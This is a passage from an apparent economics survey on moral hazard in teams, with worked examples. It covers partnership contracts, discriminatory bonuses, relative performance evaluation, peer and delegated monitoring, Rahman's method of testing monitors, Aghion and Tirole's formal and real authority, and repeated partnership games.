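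Patrick Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, worked through the same two-person example earlier, with one partner randomising between efforts of 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. An output below 1 therefore shows that the second partner deviated, and an output above 3 shows that the first did. In the later paper with Matthews, as in the calculation above, only one partner takes an inefficient action. Legros and Matthews note that the only limit on how close the partners can get to full efficiency is how much liability they can bear.

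A practical weakness is that member 1 is equally well off whether he works or idles, so the contract gives him no reason to idle exactly 1% of the time. If he always worked, member 2 could safely ease off. Legros suggests using a device that randomly and privately assigns each partner an action. He also suggests interpreting the probabilities as each partner's beliefs about the other, with nobody actually randomising. The scheme then depends on member 2 still believing that member 1 may be idle.

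### When the output shows who slacked

Some partnerships can reach full efficiency without randomising at all, and Legros and Matthews found the exact condition. Nolan Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, states it for teams in which any output that one member could cause by departing from his efficient effort is also one that any other member could cause. Let *a*ᵢ(*y*) be the effort of member *i* that would produce output *y* if everyone else worked fully. Then for every *y*,

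*y* − Σ*v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ(*y*)) must be no greater than the first-best surplus.

In the two-person example, either member could cause an output of 1.9 by supplying 0.9, at a cost of 0.405. Subtracting this cost for both members makes the left side 1.9 − 0.81 = 1.09, which exceeds the surplus of 1, so full efficiency is impossible. The two men at the truck also fail the test. Slacking costs them nothing, so with a load worth 80 the left side is 80, which exceeds their first-best surplus of 70.

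Equal sharing can achieve the first best when one person's effort is useless without the other's. Suppose output is twice the smaller of the two efforts, as when two men carry a long table and can go no faster than the slower one. The first best is still an effort of 1 each. If they share the output equally, a man who eases off by 0.1 loses 0.1 in pay and saves only 0.095 in effort. He bears only half the loss in output, but that is enough to deter him because easing off also wastes some of his partner's effort, so output falls by 0.2. Holmström's theorem does not cover this case, because output does not respond smoothly to each man's effort.

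A team can also get round the proof if its output shows that at least one member did not shirk. Suppose one lifter is stronger, so that the load is worth 78 when he slacks and 82 when his partner does. The value then identifies the shirker, who can pay the other a fine. Legros and Matthews find that when members choose from a finite list of efforts, partnerships can typically reach full efficiency. I would not rely on this in practice, because scales that read to the nearest ten would show 80 in both cases.

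Even when luck affects output, a shortfall may carry some information about who caused it. In a hypothetical example, a project can fail, do moderately well or succeed.

| | Fails | Does moderately well | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Only Ann slacks | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Only Ben slacks | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Suppose Ann pays Ben 200 if the project fails, and Ben pays Ann 100 if it does moderately well. These payments cancel out on average when both work. If Ann slacks, she loses 40 on average, and if Ben slacks, he loses 20. Larger payments deter stronger temptations to slack, and all the money stays between the two of them. The method fails if the odds change in the same way whoever slacks, because any payment that hurt Ann for slacking would then reward Ben for slacking.

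Legros and Matsushima (1991) give the necessary and sufficient condition for a partnership to sustain efficiency when output is random. They also show that, if the partners can lose only limited amounts, efficiency depends on how much they can lose on average across the partnership, regardless of which partner has the money. Who has the money does matter if the contract must meet other conditions, such as leaving every partner willing to join.

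If output reveals too little about effort, the team can use what one partner knows about another. Miller shows that in a team of at least three, it is enough for one partner to see one colleague's effort and report on it. After a shortfall, a bad report leaves the watched colleague with nothing, and a good report leaves the unwatched partners with nothing. The reporter has to report before anyone knows the output. If he expects the unwatched partners to work fully, and he and the watched colleague have done so too, a good report pays him most. He can't gain by slacking and blaming the colleague, because any shortfall costs him more in pay than he saves in effort, whichever report he makes. Full effort is then an equilibrium with a balanced budget and no fines beyond the loss of pay. With only two partners, the method fails in cases like the two-person example, because whatever the watched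 partner lost would go to the reporter, who could profit by slacking and blaming him.

### Full effort as the only equilibrium

The contracts described so far make full effort one equilibrium, but there may be others. Under the group bonus, for example, each member does nothing if he expects the other to do nothing. A principal who wants to rule this out has to pay more, and may have to pay identical workers differently. Eyal Winter proved this in *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003).

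Suppose a project is certain to succeed if two workers both work, but has a one-half chance if only one does and a one-quarter chance if neither does. Effort costs each worker 10, and the principal can pay only for success. A bonus of 20 for each makes each willing to work if the other does, since effort then raises the chance of success from one half to one, which is worth 10. But if the other slacks, effort raises the chance only from one quarter to one half, which is worth 5, so both may slack.

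To exclude that outcome, the principal must make at least one worker willing to work even if the other doesn't, which requires a bonus slightly above 40. The second worker can then expect the first to work and needs only slightly more than 20, for a total of about 60. Equal bonuses would have to be above 40 each, or about 80 in total, so the principal saves about 20 by paying one of two identical workers about twice as much as the other.

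This happens because the workers' efforts reinforce each other. Winter shows that all the rewards must differ if and only if the technology has increasing returns, meaning that each worker's effort adds more when more of the others are working. If effort adds less when others work, a bonus large enough to motivate someone whose colleagues are all working will also motivate him when they slack, so there is no need to favour anybody.

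Tiny differences between workers can decide who gets the larger bonus. If effort costs one worker 10 and the other 10.1, the cheapest arrangement pays the first about 40 and the second 20.2, a gap that would be hard to explain to the second worker.

In *Fair Team Contracts*, Chen, Castiglioni and Li (2025) ask how much a principal loses by avoiding such resentment. In their model, the principal promises each worker a share of the project's value. They call a contract fair if no two members would gain from exchanging shares, once everyone has reconsidered whether to work. In one of their examples, a project worth 1 succeeds half the time if only the first worker works, a quarter of the time if only the second does, and three quarters of the time if both do. Effort costs each worker 0.05. The smallest shares that keep both working are 10% for the first and 20% for the second, so the more productive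 worker gets less.

The worker with the 10% share would envy his colleague, who gets 20%. If they swapped shares, he would net 0.05 instead of 0.025, even though his colleague would stop working. Raising his share to about 13.3% removes the envy. The principal then keeps 0.5 on average, compared with 0.525 under the cheapest contract and 0.45 under the best contract with equal shares. Chen and colleagues show that the best fair contract always gives each worker either the minimum that keeps him working or a common floor, whichever is higher. It can earn the principal up to about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract.

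Their results cover work in which each extra contributor adds no more than he would have added to a smaller team. Winter's contracts are for the opposite case. They would fail the fairness test, because if two identical workers swapped bonuses of 40 and 20, both would keep working and the one who had received 20 would gain 20. For this kind of work, the principal has to choose between equal pay, the lowest total pay and certainty that everyone works.

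### Contracts for work the principal only partly understands

Every scheme above assumes that whoever writes the contract knows exactly what the members can do and what it costs them. The scheme with the fine of 24.6 depends heavily on this assumption. Member 1 collects the fine whenever output falls below 1, so he would spoil his colleague's work if he had a free way to do it.

Dai and Toikka (2017), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, study a principal who knows only some of the actions available to a team, while the members know them all. He judges a contract by the worst result it could produce in any situation consistent with what he knows, assuming the members play the equilibrium best for him. Everyone is risk neutral, and payments cannot be negative, which rules out fines.

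A contest can fail when workers have actions the principal has not thought of. Suppose two workers compete for a bonus that goes to whoever produces more and is split if they tie. Each can also take an unforeseen action that requires no effort, such as taking credit for the other's output. This action wins the contest if the other worker does ordinary work, but if both take it, they produce nothing. Each does at least as well by taking it, whatever the other does, and in the only equilibrium both take it, so the principal pays the bonus and gets no output.

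Dai and Toikka prove that much milder conflicts of interest can lead to the same result. They define a contract as aligning the members' interests if no two members would disagree about which of two uncertain prospects is better. This requires each member's pay to rise in a straight line with every other's. If one member's pay rose faster and faster with output while another's levelled off, the first would favour gambles that the second would rather avoid. A contract that doesn't align the members' interests gives the principal no better profit guarantee than paying nothing. Under budget balance, the only contracts that align interests give each member a fixed share of the output's value, and one of these contracts gives the best guaranteed surplus. If the principal keeps the residual, he also gets the best profit guarantee by paying each member in proportion to the output's value.

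Fixed shares hold up because they in effect give all the members the same objective. A member with share *α*ᵢ weighs *α*ᵢ times the output against his cost *c*ᵢ, which is the same as weighing the output against *c*ᵢ/*α*ᵢ. The shared objective is therefore output minus Σ*c*ᵢ/*α*ᵢ, and the efforts that maximize it are an equilibrium. Actions the principal had not thought of can raise this maximum but cannot lower it. The true surplus is at least as large as this maximum, because dividing a cost by a share overstates the cost.

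In the two-person example with equal shares, the quantity reaches its maximum of 0.5 when each person supplies 0.5. The pair can therefore always reach a surplus of at least 0.5, whatever other actions are available to them. If they have only the actions the principal knows about, they reach 0.75. The first best is 1, which this contract is not designed to secure.

The guarantee also weakens as the team grows. If each of *n* members can either do nothing at no cost or work at a cost of *c*, the known output must exceed *n*²*c* before the principal can be sure of any surplus. With five members and a cost of 10 each, it must exceed 250, although any output above 50 would cover their costs.

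Dai and Toikka suggest this may be why partnerships so often use plain profit shares, even when they have information about individual performance. The argument depends on judging contracts by their worst case. A principal who thought sabotage unlikely might reasonably accept the risk of a contest. Dai and Toikka also rule out contracts in which the principal first asks the members what they can do. With several members, such a contract has an equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth, and the principal then faces the standard problem with a known technology.

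## What monitoring adds and who does it

Monitoring means gathering information about effort beyond what one can infer from output, such as a foreman's notes or a workmate's report. A monitored team depends less on heavy fines, outsiders and gambles. But the information costs money to collect, some of it adds nothing, and whoever collects it may slack too.

### Which information is worth using

Suppose a principal already pays a risk-averse agent according to output *x*, and could also make pay depend on a signal *y*. Write *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) for the probability density of the two together when the agent's effort is *a*. Output is a sufficient statistic for the pair if somebody who knows *x* can learn nothing more about effort from *y*. In symbols,

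*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *a*)

Holmström proved in 1979 that a contract using a signal *y* can make both parties better off if and only if the density cannot be split into two factors, with effort appearing only in a factor that does not involve *y*. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

A signal can vary with effort and still be useless. If a clerk copies the output figures carelessly, the copied figures still rise when the agent works harder, but a principal who has the originals learns nothing from the copies. A signal that the agent cannot influence may be valuable. News of a flood helps a landowner interpret a poor harvest, although no farm worker caused the flood.

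Holmström illustrates the gain with a repairman who looks after one part of a machine, which can also break down because another part fails. If each part lasts half a year on average when he works as the owner wants, Holmström's formulas give the cheapest contracts that secure this effort and leave the repairman equally well off.

| What the owner knows about a breakdown after *x* years | Pay | Pay if *x* is three months |
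|---|---|---|
| Not which part failed | 4*x*² | 0.25 |
| The repairman's part failed | *x*² | 0.06 |
| The other part failed | (*x* + ½)² | 0.56 |

Average pay is 0.5 if the owner cannot tell which part failed and 0.375 if he can. The repairman would accept a fixed 0.25 for the same effort if the owner could see it, so finding out which part broke halves the extra cost of hidden effort. The owner saves money because the repairman bears less risk unrelated to his work.

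An informative signal is worth using if it is free, however noisy it is. The principal can start from the best contract based on output and add a small bonus for a good reading, balanced by a small deduction for a bad one. Halving these payments halves the incentive they provide but cuts the burden of their risk to about a quarter, so if they are small enough, the incentive outweighs the risk. Holmström concluded that even very casual supervision has some value.

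That value may still be less than the cost of supervising, and the principle does not show how large the value is. Holmström mentions that the principal can economise by investigating only after a poor result or at random. If a check reveals effort exactly and the principal can impose severe penalties, very rare checks are enough. He also warns that a principal who uses only simple contracts, such as pay that rises in a straight line, may gain nothing from an informative signal.

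### Judging workers against each other

Holmström extended the principle to several agents in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Let *y* now stand for all the available measures together. Member *i*'s pay needs to depend only on a summary of them, *T*ᵢ(*y*), if

*f*(*y*; *a*) = *h*ᵢ(*T*ᵢ(*y*); *a*) · *p*ᵢ(*y*; *a*₋ᵢ)

where *a*₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's efforts. The second factor does not involve member *i*'s own effort. A colleague's result therefore belongs in his pay only if it helps the principal to infer what he himself did.

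For example, two salespeople in the same town might have the results *x*₁ = *a*₁ + *η* + *ε*₁ and *x*₂ = *a*₂ + *η* + *ε*₂. The shock *η*, which might be the state of the local economy, affects both and has variance 3. The shocks *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ are each person's own luck and each have variance 1. All three shocks are independent and normally distributed, so each result has variance 4.

If the employer bases the first person's pay on *x*₁ − *βx*₂, the variance of this measure is 4 − 6*β* + 4*β*², which reaches its minimum of 1.75 at *β* = 0.75. Subtracting the colleague's whole result would leave a variance of 2, because it would bring in more of the colleague's own luck. Using the average result of three colleagues can reduce the variance to 1.3, and using the average of nine can reduce it to about 1.1. It can never fall below 1, because nobody else's results contain information about the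 first person's own luck.

With less noise, the employer can tie pay more closely to results. Suppose that the worker dislikes an effort of *a* as much as losing *a*²/2 in pay, that he dislikes a pay variance of *v* as much as losing *v*/2, and that his pay rises linearly with the measure. The best rate of pay is then 1/(1 + *V*), where *V* is the variance of the measure, and the worker's effort equals that rate. Comparing him with one colleague raises his effort from 0.20 to 0.36, which is still far below the first best of 1.

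Without the common shock, each person's result has variance 1, and basing pay on the difference between the two results would double this to 2. A contest would make both people's pay riskier without revealing anything more about their efforts. This is why Holmström called competition worthless in itself and useful only for extracting information.

Comparison also gives the two a reason to collude. If both ease off by 1, the measure *x*₁ − 0.75*x*₂ falls by only 0.25, so each loses much less than he would by easing off alone.

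When a team makes a single indivisible output, separate results like these have to come from ratings of its members. A supervisor's leniency is then a common shock, which comparing his ratings can remove. In *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations*, Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv study how a firm should assign monitors to workers. They find that a monitor should spread his attention over several workers if his errors tend to run in the same direction, because the firm can then compare the workers, but should concentrate on one if his errors tend to offset one another.

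### When workmates can see each other

Coworkers often see effort that a manager misses. In *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, Gershkov and Winter (2014) find that this visibility can reduce the need for a manager to monitor, even if coworkers never report what they see.

In this model, workers decide in turn whether to work, and each has some chance of seeing what any earlier worker did. The principal learns whether the project succeeded and can buy a noisy check on each worker, with more accurate checks costing more. He cannot impose fines. The cheapest contract pays a worker only if the project succeeds and the check shows no sign of shirking.

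In Winter's example, a two-worker project succeeds with probability one if both work, one half if only one works, and one quarter if neither does. Working costs each worker 10. The table gives the average payment needed to keep each worker working, with and without a check that is right 90% of the time.

| | No check | 90% accurate check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worker, if the second never sees him | 20.0 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
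| First worker, if the second always sees him | 13.3 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Second worker | 20.0 | 10.6 | 9.4 |

The second worker's bonus is just large enough to make him work when the first worker does. If he sees the first worker shirk, his own effort would add less to the chance of success, so he shirks too. By shirking, the first worker therefore cuts the chance of success to one quarter instead of one half. Because he has more to lose, he needs a smaller bonus and the principal gains less from checking him. Nobody acts after the second worker and can react to his shirking, so the principal should check him more closely. Gershkov and Winter prove that the same pattern holds for longer sequences of identical workers.

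This depends on the workers' efforts reinforcing each other. Suppose instead that one worker's effort alone gives a three-quarters chance of success. Effort then raises the chance of success more when the other worker shirks, so the second worker keeps working whatever he sees, and being watched by him gives the first no extra reason to work. The same check is now worth 29 for each worker, however much they see of each other. Gershkov and Winter therefore expect managers to watch people who do identical jobs side by side more closely than people whose tasks feed into one another.

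The deterrent is fragile even when efforts reinforce each other. It works only if a worker who sees shirking lets the project suffer, so someone who keeps going out of loyalty to a customer would remove it. The principal must also commit to checking in advance, because if everyone is working, he would prefer to save the cost.

### Which members to assess together

A principal who cannot assess every worker separately can divide the team into groups and assess each group as a whole. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021) study how he should choose the groups. In their model, each worker has his own task, and effort raises his chance of completing it. For each group, the principal learns only whether every member completed his task. He can pay bonuses but not impose fines.

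Suppose a principal has four workers, and effort costs each worker 10. A worker who tries always completes his task, and one who shirks completes it half the time. The cost of securing effort depends on whether the principal wants everyone working to be the only equilibrium or will accept it as one possible equilibrium.

| Groups | Total pay if work is one equilibrium | Total pay if work is the only equilibrium |
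|---|---|---|
| One group of four | 80 | 300 |
| A group of three and one worker alone | 80 | 160 |
| Two pairs | 80 | 120 |
| Four workers assessed separately | 80 | 80 |

In the middle column, finer monitoring saves no money. A worker who is confident that his colleagues will work knows that his own effort will raise the group's chance of a good result from one half to one, so a bonus of 20 is enough to motivate him in a group of any size.

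Workers' confidence in each other matters once the principal wants to rule out shirking altogether. In a pair, as in Winter's example, the worker who cannot rely on his colleague needs a bonus of 40 and the other needs 20. In a group of four, the bonuses are 160, 80, 40 and 20. Each extra member doubles the largest bonus, so two pairs cost less than a group of three and one worker alone.

Halac and colleagues find that when workers' effort costs differ, the principal should mix them within groups. Suppose effort costs two of the four workers 10 and the other two 20. The principal must pay 160 in total bonuses if each low-cost worker is paired with a high-cost one, but 180 if like is paired with like. In each pair, the worker who must work without relying on the other gets double the basic bonus. Mixing saves money because this can always be the low-cost worker, whose basic bonus is smaller.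 If the production process allows only neighbouring tasks to share an assessment, the principal tends instead to put high-cost workers in smaller groups.

Halac and colleagues cite an Indian garment manufacturer whose teams combine stronger managers with weaker workers, or the reverse. This fits their prediction, but the firm's managers said the aim was to bring every team up to a minimum standard, which a firm might want regardless of the bonuses it paid.

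### When a firm should ignore the team's result

The same concern about colleagues can make it worthwhile for a firm to ignore good information. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2022), in *Monitoring Team Members*, study a firm that sees whether its team succeeds and receives a noisy signal about each worker. The workers' efforts reinforce each other, the firm cannot impose fines, and one worker's pay cannot depend on the signal about another.

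Suppose the individual signals in Winter's two-worker project are right 90% of the time. If the firm can rely on each worker to expect the other to work, its best contract pays each of them only when the team succeeds and his own signal is good. This contract costs 21.2 on average and uses all the information, as the informativeness principle recommends. But a worker who doubts that his colleague will work would shirk under it. To make both working the only equilibrium, the firm can choose among these arrangements.

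| How the firm pays the two workers | Average total pay |
|---|---|
| Both on team success and their own signals | 31.8 |
| Both on their own signals alone | 22.5 |
| One on his own signal alone, the other on both measures | 21.8 |

The firm pays least when it ignores the team's result in setting one worker's pay, even though that result contains evidence about his effort. That worker's pay then no longer depends on his colleague, so he has no reason to worry about the colleague's effort. The colleague can therefore rely on him, and the firm can safely base the colleague's pay on both measures.

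Camboni and Porcellacchia also let workers choose, before the firm offers contracts, how easy they will be to measure. If everyone expects the favourable equilibrium, each worker prefers to be hard to measure. In the example, a worker would average 20 if his signal were pure noise but only 10.6 if it were 90% accurate.

This changes when the firm wants certainty. If both signals were pure noise, it would have to pay one worker 40 and the other 20, and a worker can win the better contract by making himself slightly easier to measure than his colleague. Each keeps responding to the other in this way until the better contract is no longer worth having, and the firm gains everything the workers give up. Camboni and Porcellacchia call this a self-promotion trap because the workers end up more closely watched and earn no more than they would have in the favourable equilibrium if neither had done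 this.

### Hiring somebody to watch

Alchian and Demsetz had the owner do the monitoring, but he may not be the best person for it. Suppose a worker receives 40 unless the employer proves that he shirked, effort costs him 10, and a check costs the employer 2. Working is worthwhile for him only if the chance of a check is at least one in four. But if he always works, checking saves the employer nothing, so the employer stops. The employer saves 40 only when a check catches the worker shirking, so checks cover their cost only if he shirks at least 5% of the time.

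Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, shows that a principal can gain by hiring a supervisor who is no better at monitoring than he is, when neither can commit to monitoring and whoever monitors learns the result privately. Delegation lets the principal regulate incentives better and commit to a wider range of wages.

In the inspection example, the employer's reward for catching a shirker is the wage he saves, so he cannot change one without the other. If he hires a supervisor, he can set the supervisor's reward separately from the wage. A reward of 200 for proof of shirking would keep the supervisor checking even if the worker shirked only 1% of the time. A supervisor also makes promises of bonuses easier to believe, because the supervisor does not pay them and so saves nothing by concealing good work.

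A reward of 200 would also give the supervisor and the worker a reason to stage shirking and split the money, much as Eswaran and Kotwal's outsider could profit by bribing a team member. Strausz finds that such collusion limits the size of the rewards and weakens the principal's ability to commit, but that the principal still benefits from hiring a supervisor because incentives improve.

The harm from collusion depends on what the supervisor can do with his evidence. Kessler (2000), in *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships*, finds that collusion imposes no extra cost if the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. Sufficiently precise monitoring can then achieve the first best even with limited punishments. Collusion becomes costly when he can forge evidence. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, study a supervisor whose information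 nobody can verify and who can make side deals with the agent before and after the agent acts. They find that he is useful only if the principal appoints him before the agent chooses effort.

### Testing the monitor

Sometimes only the monitor can know whether he did his job. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same flaw, and a flat wage gives him no reason to count. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She then pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and none on the others, so he has to count to be sure of his pay.

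Rahman applies this to a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson, each of whom bears a cost of 1 if he does his job. The principal usually asks Friday to work but occasionally secretly asks him to shirk. Suppose he asks Friday to shirk 5% of the time and Robinson to monitor 10% of the time. He pays nothing unless he has asked Robinson to monitor, in which case he pays them as follows.

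| | Robinson reports work | Robinson reports shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's instruction was to work | Robinson 1.05, Friday 10 | Nothing to either |
| Friday's instruction was to shirk | Nothing to either | Robinson 20, Friday nothing |

If Robinson monitors, his report always matches the instruction. He receives 2 on average and nets 1 after his cost. If he rests, he also averages 1, whether he always reports work and is right 95% of the time or always reports shirking and is right 5% of the time. So he is willing to monitor, and slightly larger payments would make him prefer it. Friday is willing to work because he has a one-in-ten chance of earning 10, which covers his cost of 1.

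The arrangement works only if Friday keeps his instruction secret from Robinson. If he reveals it, Robinson can rest and still report what the principal wants to hear, and Friday can slack while Robinson vouches for him. Rahman points out that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, but it is not a safe one because both would gain by talking.

The principal has to keep his promises and prove which instruction he gave, although Rahman shows that if he cannot prove it, he can rely on asking Friday whether he worked. The principal also needs enough money for rare but large payments. If he tests Robinson only once in a thousand times, the reward for detecting the planted shirking has to be about 1,000. Friday also does less work when he is told to shirk for a test, although Rahman suggests that the principal could instead give him a harmless instruction, such as to wear socks of a different colour.

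Neither Robinson nor Friday can be the principal. Robinson would have to pay Friday out of his own pocket, so he would never confirm that Friday had worked. Friday would know the answers to his own trick questions, and he could avoid paying Robinson by disobeying his own instruction. At least when the parties will not deal with each other again, this is a direct objection to Alchian and Demsetz's view that the monitor should own the residual.

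Rahman finds similar tests in many occupations. Airport security managers superimpose images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, retailers send in mystery shoppers, and police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Most of these tests should be easier to run than the test with Friday, because the person being tested has no workmate who knows the answer. Their popularity does not show how well they work, since an inspector who learns to recognise the planted images can pass without paying much attention to real luggage.

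Rahman shows that a principal can avoid an endless chain of monitors watching monitors, even though tests cannot catch every way a monitor might depart from his instructions. The principal only has to discourage departures that would change the probability of some report. If a departure leaves all the probabilities unchanged, whatever the worker does, the monitor is still collecting the same information. Undetectable departures by the worker still matter, because if Friday can play solitaire without effort and it looks exactly like work to any monitor, no payment scheme will make him work.

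Adding monitors does not solve the problem of collusion. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain in which each guardian watches another and any two neighbours can make a corrupt bargain to avoid a punishment. He finds that if the guardians care only about money, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. The person watched may also use threats instead of bribes, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel study in the case of whistleblowers who fear retaliation.

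## Delegated authority, repeated dealings and the meaning of trust

In most models of monitoring, an agent works harder when the principal watches more closely. But closer monitoring can reduce his effort when his job is to find out what to do, because a principal who has looked into the question herself may overrule him. Aghion and Tirole (1997) analyse this case in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*.

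### The cost of being able to overrule

Suppose the head of a company hires an engineer to look for a new project. The possible projects all look alike at first and some would be disastrous, so neither of them wants to choose blindly. The engineer can make an effort, at a cost to him of *g*(*e*), that gives him a chance *e* of learning what every project would be worth to each of them. The head can investigate too, and has a chance *E* of learning the same. Her favourite project would bring her a profit of *B*, and his favourite would bring him a private benefit of *b*, such as useful experience or an easier life. She can expect a fraction *α* of *B* if his favourite goes ahead, and he can expect a fraction *β* of *b* if hers does.

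Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. If the head has kept the right to decide but has learned nothing, she does best to approve whatever the engineer proposes, so he has real authority. If she has learned the answer, she picks her own favourite and his work makes no difference. His payoff is therefore

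*Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

and he investigates up to the point where (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*). With *b* = 1 and a cost of *e*²/2, he makes an effort of 1 if she never looks, but only 0.5 if she has an even chance of finding the answer herself.

If she gives him the right to decide, he follows her advice only when he has learned nothing. The condition becomes (1 − *βE*)*b* = *g*′(*e*). If her favourite is worth half as much to him as his own, and she still has an even chance of finding the answer, his effort rises to 0.75.

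After delegating, though, she would investigate less, because she can use what she learns only when he has failed to find out. Suppose *B* = 1 and investigating costs her 0.75*E*². Once she delegates, she stops investigating and he makes sure of finding out. Whether she gains from delegating depends on how much his favourite project is worth to her.

| Value of his favourite project to her (*α*) | Her chance of learning if she keeps authority | His chance of learning if she keeps authority | Her net payoff if she keeps authority | Her net payoff if she delegates |
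|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 0.37 | 0.25 |

With these costs, she is better off delegating if *α* is above about 0.41. Below that, the engineer's extra effort goes into finding projects she does not much want.

Aghion and Tirole contrast this with embezzlement or tax evasion, where both sides know in advance which action is wrong and more checking makes the agent behave better. Many jobs contain both kinds of work, so the head might do well to audit the engineer's expenses closely but leave his choice of project alone.

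If the head keeps formal authority, she may still want to commit to investigating less. The engineer would not believe a promise to stay away from the office, since she could always come back. Having too many subordinates is more convincing. In the model, a firm does best to give a manager so many subordinates that adding one more would lose money if nobody's behaviour changed, because her lack of time encourages all of them to investigate. Urgent decisions have a similar effect, since she has little time to check a proposal before it loses its value. She could also let the engineer start without approval and stop him later. Because stopping him would involve some expense, she would do it only when a lot was at stake.

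Authority also affects what the engineer tells her. Suppose he knows something that would make her investigation easier. If she finds the answer, he gets *βb*, but he loses the chance *e* of getting his own favourite, worth *b*. He therefore keeps quiet if *β* is less than *e*. An engineer with an 80% chance of success on his own would share what he knew only if her favourite was worth at least 80% as much to him as his own. If the decision is his, he has no reason to hide anything, because she cannot use the information to overrule him.

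In the basic model, money does not motivate the engineer. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption and find that performance pay increases his real authority. He investigates more, and she checks less because she must pay him part of any profit. If the bonus exceeds his private benefit, he recommends her favourite anyway.

### Letting one team member hire another

A principal can also hand over the right to make contracts. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study a client who wants a building from an architect and a builder. The builder can tell from the plans whether the architect worked hard, but nobody else can see the builder's effort. The client learns only whether the project succeeds, and neither worker has savings to pay a fine.

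If the client asks the builder to report on the architect but does not tie the builder's pay to the report, the builder will accept a small bribe to praise poor plans. Baliga and Sjöström ask whether the client does better to pay one of the two and let that person hire the other.

Suppose the project succeeds 80% of the time if the builder and the architect both work hard, 40% if only one does and 20% if neither does, and hard work costs each 10. If the client pays them separately and only for success, each needs a bonus of 25, so the client pays 40 on average. Suppose instead that the client promises the builder 37.5 for a success, and the builder promises the architect 12.5 of it if her plans are good.

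- The architect can expect 10, which covers her effort.
- The builder keeps 25 from a success, which is just enough to make him work, and he nets 10 on average.
- If he accepted poor plans and paid the architect nothing, he would net at most 7.5.

The client now pays 30 on average, as little as she would have paid if the builder could be relied on to report honestly.

The builder may save money by ordering poor plans. To prevent this when good plans cost the architect 30 to draw, the client has to raise the builder's payment to 75, or 60 on average, although 50 would cover the architect's cost and motivate the builder's own work.

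Baliga and Sjöström find that the architect should do the hiring when her effort is expensive compared with the builder's and their efforts reinforce each other. Good plans make the builder's work more productive, so a smaller bonus motivates him. For example, suppose the chance of success when neither works is 30% instead of 20%, and effort costs the architect 40 and the builder 2. The architect can motivate the builder with a bonus of 5 if the plans are good, but would have to promise him 20 if they were poor. The client must pay 100 for a success if the builder is in charge and only 90 if the architect is. With a payment of 90, the two workers together would be better off by 4 if the architect slacked, but the gain would go to the builder, who has no money to pay her for slacking.

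All this assumes that the two workers can make binding agreements about anything they both see. If the builder had enough savings, the client could sell him the project, and he would then want good plans for his own sake. A client can also do better than delegation by keeping reports or wages secret, which makes bribes hard to enforce. But secret reports fail if the client can collude too, because she would persuade the builder to criticise the architect so that she could avoid paying the architect's wage.

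### Working together again

Colleagues who expect to keep working together can punish slacking without a contract. In the two-person team that shares output equally, each member nets 0.5 a period if both supply the first-best effort of 1. If one cuts his effort to 0.5 while the other works fully, he nets 0.625. Suppose both have agreed to switch to the one-shot equilibrium efforts after any shortfall, so that each then nets 0.375. A member who slacks gains 0.125 once and loses 0.125 in every later period.

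How much the later losses matter depends on the discount factor *δ*, the value today of one unit received next period. It is lower if people are impatient or if the work may end soon. The later losses are worth 0.125 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so full effort is an equilibrium if *δ* is at least 0.5. In this example, the threshold is the same for a team of any size. In a team of ten, a member who slacks gains 0.405 once and loses 0.405 in every later period.

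Nobody has to know who slacked, since everyone suffers together, and there is no outsider to tempt. More generally, Fudenberg and Maskin proved that two sufficiently patient players who can see each other's actions can come as close as they like to any efficient outcome that leaves both better off than they could guarantee by themselves. Here the members see only output, but when luck doesn't affect output, they can tell from it whether someone slacked.

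As with the group bonus, the threat fails if the members expect to call it off after a shortfall.

### Why luck makes repetition less effective

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, showed that luck can prevent partners from achieving efficiency, however patient they are. In their example, two partners work on a project that either succeeds or fails. The probability of success equals the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1, and success is worth 1 to each partner. In the case they illustrate, a partner's effort of *a* reduces that partner's payoff by 2.8*a*².

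| | Effort of each | Chance of success | Payoff of each per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 |
| Efficient effort, if nobody had to enforce it | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 |
| Efficient effort, enforced by joint punishment | 0.36 | 71% | 0.07 |
| Best equilibrium of the repeated game | 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 |

The third row follows from a short calculation. A success is worth 2 to the pair but only 1 to each partner, so each will supply the efficient effort only if a failure also reduces his future payoffs by 1. But 29% of projects fail even when both partners make this effort, so the punishments reduce each partner's payoff by an average of 0.29 a period, leaving only 0.07. They would do better not to cooperate. More patient partners can spread the punishment over more periods, but its total value must still be 1, so they are no better off.

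In the best equilibrium, the partners avoid this loss by working harder than is efficient, which itself lowers their payoffs. If each supplies effort of 0.5, the project is certain to succeed, so a failure proves that somebody slacked, and the partners never have to carry out the punishment. This works only if they are very patient, with a discount factor of at least 0.98, because going back to the one-shot equilibrium would lower each partner's payoff by only about 0.03 a period.

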